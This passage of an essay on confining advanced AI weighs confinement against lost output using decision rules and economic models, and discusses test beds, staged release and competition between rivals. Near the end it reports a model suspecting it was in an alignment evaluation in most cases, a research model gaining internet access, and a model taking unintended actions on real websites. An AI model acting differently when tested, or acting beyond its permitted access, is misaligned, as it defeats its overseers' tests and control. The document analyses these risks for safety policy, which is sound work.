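Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. One is that an AI can't tell whether it has succeeded at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-Bench, a coding test.

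His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Markets generate information when millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy. Before anyone offers a product, that information doesn't exist in any database, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator can't supply it.

This goes too far if it means nobody can predict demand. A café that has never sold iced coffee can make a decent guess at demand from its sales of iced tea and from what other cafés sell, and an informed AI could read far more of these records than any owner. Some uncertainty will remain, and the café can resolve it only by putting iced coffee on the menu.

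People can sell the coffee for a confined AI, however. They can try its suggestion for a week and tell it how many cups they sold, as they would report a laboratory result. Reed's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that receives no news from outside than against one that receives news but can't act outside. But relaying every reply through a person would make practice very slow for skills that depend on thousands of quick exchanges, such as negotiating.

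The best test of Reed's claim would be to train one copy of a model in a simulated shop, then give it and a copy without that training each a real shop to run. Vending-Bench and Project Vend instead measured what existing models could do. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of supermarkets, online stores and a whole company, but these are also agent benchmarks. The evidence on Reed's claim is therefore indirect.

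Some of the evidence supports Reed. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds simulated training tasks, where a single engineer may spend a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure in a leading model. If practice in one simulated task readily improved performance at others, developers would have less need to fix failures one at a time. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how far this training generalises.

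Work on robots, however, suggests that skills learned in simulation can transfer to the real world. Hickok's best policy was trained only in simulation, yet it succeeded in just over half of its attempts on a real table. But the physics of a table is much easier to simulate than what customers want.

Claudius became a better shopkeeper although Anthropic never trained a model specifically for the job, which suggests that general ability and good tools can replace a lot of practice. But the shop still needed real experience, and Anthropic's staff did much of the learning by watching Claudius fail with real customers and rewriting its instructions.

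Petersson recommends that large companies build a "shadow copy" of themselves, in which an AI makes decisions alongside the real management. If its decisions never took effect, the AI would in effect be confined but informed, with a steady supply of real orders, prices and complaints. Managers could see whether it forgot to order bread or agreed to an illegal contract, but they would learn much less about how well its prices would work. If the real café sells 100 cups of coffee at $4, managers would have to charge $3 there to find out how many cups would sell at that price.

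## When is containment worth the output it costs?

A company that runs its AI only in a shadow copy gives up some profit for the sake of safety. Anyone who confines an AI makes a similar exchange, and a simple rule shows when it is a good one. Confine the AI if

Δp × L > (1 − R) × B

where Δp is the amount by which confinement lowers the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, R is the retained share, and B is the total benefit of an unconfined AI. The left side is the average loss that confinement prevents, and the right side is the benefit it gives up.

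Suppose an unconfined AI would bring benefits of 100 in some unit, and a confined one would retain a fifth of them, close to the 18% in the example based on past economic growth. Confinement then loses 80 units of benefit. Suppose it also lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Confinement is worthwhile if a catastrophe would do 2,000 units of harm, because it prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, but not if the harm would be only 1,000, because the average loss prevented is then 50.

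The rule slightly understates the case for confinement because it leaves out the benefits lost when an AI causes a catastrophe and stops delivering them. If confinement lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, counting those lost benefits adds 9 to what confinement saves, which changes neither answer. They would matter more if the risk were very high.

With these figures, people should confine the AI if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than 16 times as large as the AI's benefits. The answer depends greatly on whose losses and benefits they count, but not on the unit they use.

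The rule assumes permanent confinement, but temporary confinement sacrifices far less output. Suppose the benefits of 100 arrive evenly over 50 years, at 2 a year. Two years of confinement would then sacrifice 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 2,000, those two years need to lower the risk by only 0.16 percentage points, compared with 4 points for permanent confinement. However, releasing a dangerous AI unchanged after two years merely postpones the danger, so the delay is worthwhile only if people use it to make the AI safer or to find out that they shouldn't release it.

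### Future people and living people

Two papers on delay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom reach very different conclusions, mainly because they count different people. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who could ever live. Bostrom estimates that if humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay.

Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a century of confinement is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in ten million.

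This argument supports only temporary confinement. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes cases where humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. If people couldn't settle the galaxies without advanced AI, confining every such AI forever would be such a catastrophe.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

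(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. A catastrophe costs a living person 40 years, and success brings 1,360 extra ones.

The 97% cut-off is not a recommendation. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers, and small changes to his assumptions lower the cut-off considerably. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before it, which is his middle assumption, his formula gives 44%. If people don't discount the future but AI adds only 20 years to their lives, it gives 33%.

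A useful confined AI would also lower the cut-off. Suppose it is perfectly safe while confined and provides a fifth of the 1,360 extra years. People can then expect to live 40 + 272 = 312 years without releasing it, and releasing it lengthens the average life only if the chance of disaster is below 78%.

Bostrom is mainly interested in how long to wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If an AI could prevent all these deaths from the day of its release, 62 million people it could have saved would die during each year of confinement. But a 5-percentage-point fall in the probability that all 8.3 billion people die would save 415 million lives on average, which is almost seven years of deaths. So even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept several years of delay for a fall that large.

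In Bostrom's simplest timing model, work on safety removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. The wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk at the start, m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r = −ln(1 − g). If the logarithm is negative, the best wait is zero. Roughly speaking, it is worth waiting as long as the risk from AI falls by more in a year than a person's chance of dying of something else in that year. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

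| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is very high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

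The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls it "abhorrent" to argue for accelerating AI in present circumstances, and includes Bostrom's paper in this criticism. Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy, and deliberately sets aside the interests of future generations. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding what to do, because many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and a model in which AI is launched at a 19% risk of extinction gives that wish no weight.

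If a confined AI produced useful medicines, keeping it confined for longer would become more attractive. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to fully deploy a superintelligence would then carry no greater risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He notes that specialised AI might produce such a breakthrough before that deployment.

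### Higher incomes or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answer depends mostly on how much people who are already rich value extra income.

In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, it is best to use the AI for 40 years. Incomes then rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If well-being instead has a ceiling, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, when incomes have risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to use the AI at all, with or without a ceiling.

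One of Jones's formulas for well-being with a ceiling is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption per person and today's American average is 1. Death counts as zero. Life today is worth 6, doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7. Jones chose the 7 to match the high value that Americans place on staying alive.

Infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better than it is today. If incomes would otherwise stay the same, infinite wealth would be worth an extinction risk of up to 1/7, or 14%. Jones assumes incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI, which halves the cut-off to 7%.

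Longer lives don't run into this ceiling. In Jones's second model, people take a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI, and the AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. With the same formula for well-being, the highest acceptable risks are:

| What the AI brings | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
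| Infinite income immediately | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29% |
| Infinite income immediately and half the death rate | 30% |

Although Jones doesn't discuss confinement, his second model can be used to work out which benefits a confined AI most needs to deliver. Suppose a free AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate. If a confined AI also halves the death rate but leaves growth at 2%, releasing it is worth an additional risk of at most 4.3%. If it instead brings 10% growth but no medical progress, that limit rises to 25%. Measured by well-being, the confined AI retains about 85% of the free AI's benefits in the first case and 13% in the second.

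On these assumptions, whether a confined AI can help develop medicines matters much more than whether it can run a shop. That favours confinement, because people have to carry out the clinical trials whether or not the AI that designed the drug is confined.

But Jones's results depend heavily on his assumptions. If his model gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% in the case with longer lives and infinite income. The model also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people see these as different, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

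Jones (2025) estimates the monetary value of reducing risk in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output and the risk of death was around 0.3%.

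In Jones's main example, it is best to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years on reducing the risk. He assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. He leaves future generations out of both calculations.

Output lost by confining an AI is a cost, just as money spent on safety research is. Suppose an unconfined AI would raise the average American's income by 30%, or $25,500 a year, for 20 years. If a confined AI delivers a fifth of this gain, confinement costs each person 0.8 × $25,500 × 20 = $408,000. Reducing risk by 5 percentage points is worth $500,000 to each person, so confinement is worthwhile if it achieves that. A reduction of 4 points is worth $400,000, slightly less than confinement costs. This comparison leaves out medicine,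 which Jones's earlier paper suggests could be the largest benefit.

The answer also varies from person to person. Jones observes that extra income is worth more to poor people, so they have more reason to gamble on AI. Bostrom says the same about people who are old or ill, since they may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. Any global policy will therefore be too cautious for some people and too reckless for others.

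### Opening one channel at a time

Containment can be partial, because people can open an AI's output channels one at a time. Each channel raises both the benefits and the risk of catastrophe. A channel is worth opening if the benefit it adds is greater than the added probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss that catastrophe would cause. The table below uses invented numbers.

| Channel | Added benefit | Added risk, in percentage points | Average loss if a catastrophe costs 2,000 |
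|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and programs that people can check | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Designs for medicines and machines, which people test | 35 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Services that pass through a person | 15 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Direct action in the world | 40 | 3.0 | 60 |

If people open all four channels, they gain 100 and lose 100 on average, which is no better than sealing the AI completely. If they open only the first two, they gain 45 and lose 22. If a catastrophe caused a loss of only 1,000, the average losses would be half as large, and every channel would be worth opening.

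Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that an AI stops being safe once it has enough influence to be useful, would assign the designs a much larger risk. If the designs added 3 percentage points of risk instead of 1, the average loss from them would be 60, and people should keep that channel closed. People would still gain something from the proofs, but little compared with what an unconfined AI could offer.

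In practice, the hard part is estimating the numbers in the third column, which nobody knows. Watching a confined AI might help.

### What is a test bed worth?

Chalmers designed his staged release to answer this sort of question. People would watch the AIs at each stage before giving them more access to the real world, and could stop at any stage, losing only the benefits of the later ones. He suggested that people might have to decide whether to continue when the AIs begin to design systems as intelligent as themselves.

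Bostrom's more detailed models support a similar plan. Before advanced AI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on advanced ones. Once it exists, they can run it in constrained environments, examine its behaviour and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. For many initial levels of risk, the best pause in these models lasts from a few months to a few years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the AI quickly and pause just before deploying it widely.

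That advice relies on the burst of progress, which is an assumption. If researchers learn less from studying the finished system than Bostrom expects, a fast approach will leave them less time to prepare for the most dangerous stage.

Bostrom also models tests that give information about the risk without reducing it. People start out treating 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely probabilities of catastrophe, so their average estimate is 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass should lower the average estimate to about 20%, and a second to about 12% (ignoring any improvements between tests). The tests screen out most of the very risky systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

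Suppose people would release the AI at an estimated risk of 15% but not at 50%. They would keep it confined without tests but release it after two passes, so the test bed would recover all the benefits that permanent confinement would have given up. If the AI fails, the test bed has prevented people from releasing a system that is probably dangerous. In both cases, the confined AI has been valuable even without producing any proofs or medicines.

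*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes the most ambitious test bed of this kind. Jacob Cannell's simulated societies are for testing AI designs, and he doesn't expect them to yield products. The human judges' scores never enter the simulated world, so the agents can't learn to please the judges. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts. At the end of a run, the operators could bring back all the other agents, living and dead, and let them choose which of several winners' worlds to live in. A winner who had treated others well should attract more of them.

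Cannell doesn't expect the simbox to cost much. Developers have to train many experimental systems anyway, and they could train them in simulated worlds for about the same price. Once a design had passed, they would train it once more with access to the real world. Cannell put the cost of this extra run at less than $10 million, on the assumption that an AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain for 30 years:

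10¹⁶ calculations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵ calculations

The estimate depends on AI learning mainly from its own experience in games and virtual worlds, as Cannell expected. To make an uninformed version of today's language models, developers would have to write or simulate a substitute for much of human culture, and the result might be very different from the AI they meant to test. They would also have to consider whether the agents could suffer.

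Cannell compares the simbox to ordinary engineering, pointing out that engineers now test even nuclear weapons in simulation. The comparison makes the simbox seem more reliable than it is. Weapons designers can check their simulations against measurements from more than a thousand real explosions, but nobody has measured how a superintelligent AI treats people once it has power over them.

Armstrong warns in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* that good behaviour in a virtual world doesn't make an AI safe in the real one. This warning applies to both Chalmers's and Cannell's proposals. Chalmers would release the same AI he had observed into surroundings it had never encountered. Cannell would train the approved design again on real-world information, and the new AI might have different values from the ones he tested.

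The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its aims match its makers'. Bostrom's calculation works only if dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. If both pass equally often, people should still put the risk at 50% after any number of passes.

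Bad behaviour in a simulation is more informative than good behaviour. Armstrong recommends using virtual worlds to discover how an AI can go wrong. If a simulated AI betrays its neighbours as soon as it becomes powerful, its designers learn something important even if the simulated world is crude. A test bed therefore provides better evidence for keeping an AI confined than for letting it out, which makes it less valuable than the staged plans suggest. It can still prevent a great deal of harm if it exposes even one dangerous design.

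### What laboratories already give up

AI companies have recently accepted some restrictions of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company has ended live internet access during training and can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, which is a modest version of staged release.

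Anthropic described a similar step in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

The most obvious loss from OpenAI's pause was eleven days of work. Continuing to train without the live web probably hinders mathematics only a little, since the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had only a stored copy. It may hinder tasks such as booking travel or dealing with suppliers more, because websites change and other people respond. Anthropic's restriction also limits safety research, because a model's behaviour on a copy of a website is weaker evidence of what it would do on the real one.

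These companies have accepted restrictions that are temporary or that leave most of the benefits intact, and they still sell models that can use the web. Their behaviour shows that companies can tolerate some confinement, but it is very weak evidence about whether a company would keep a profitable AI confined for years.

### Rivals who don't confine their AI

Competition makes long confinement less likely. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company constrained its AI so tightly that it couldn't act, a more reckless developer's AI would control the future instead. Chalmers earlier expected commercial and military competition to push developers towards ignoring safety constraints.

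The decision rule shows how this can happen even if everyone understands the danger. Suppose two countries each have an advanced AI and share the world's benefits and losses equally. As before, the total benefits are 100, a catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000, and confinement keeps a fifth of the benefits. Each AI adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

If one country confines its AI, it gives up 0.8 × 50 = 40. The risk falls by 2.5 percentage points, which saves that country 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, so it does better to leave its AI free. The same is true of the other country. But if both confine their AIs, each gives up 40 and saves 50. Each country would therefore gain 10 from an agreement that both kept, but 25 if only the other country kept it.

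Confinement by one country still helps the world in this example, because it saves 50 across both countries and gives up 40 in output. But if the rival's AI takes over the work that the confined one no longer does, some of the benefits and some of the risk return, and confinement achieves less.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce the total risk, because a developer with a better containment method may launch a more dangerous AI.

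Shared rules could remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Bostrom considers several ways to arrange a pause, including one in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new law and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says the leaders are at most a few months ahead of their rivals. A pause as long as OpenAI's would use up an eighth of a three-month lead.

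A government could require an advanced AI to meet safety standards before developers release it, though Bostrom thinks precise standards would be difficult to write. He suggests that if the United States and China were in a close race, both might temporarily suspend large training runs, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres are idle.

He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to secret projects or less cooperative countries, a national security exemption could shift it to the military, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These are good reasons to design an agreement carefully, but they don't show that competition makes confinement hopeless. Several also apply less strongly to a rule that lets countries keep developing and using confined AI.

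In the example of the two countries, a complete halt would make each country give up 50 in benefits and save it 50, so neither would gain by agreeing to it. Under confinement, each would give up only 40, because it would keep a fifth of the benefits. An agreement to confine AI could therefore be easier to reach than an agreement to stop. It would probably be harder to enforce, because inspectors can tell from electricity use whether a data centre is idle, but they would have to examine its software and connections to know whether its AI is confined.
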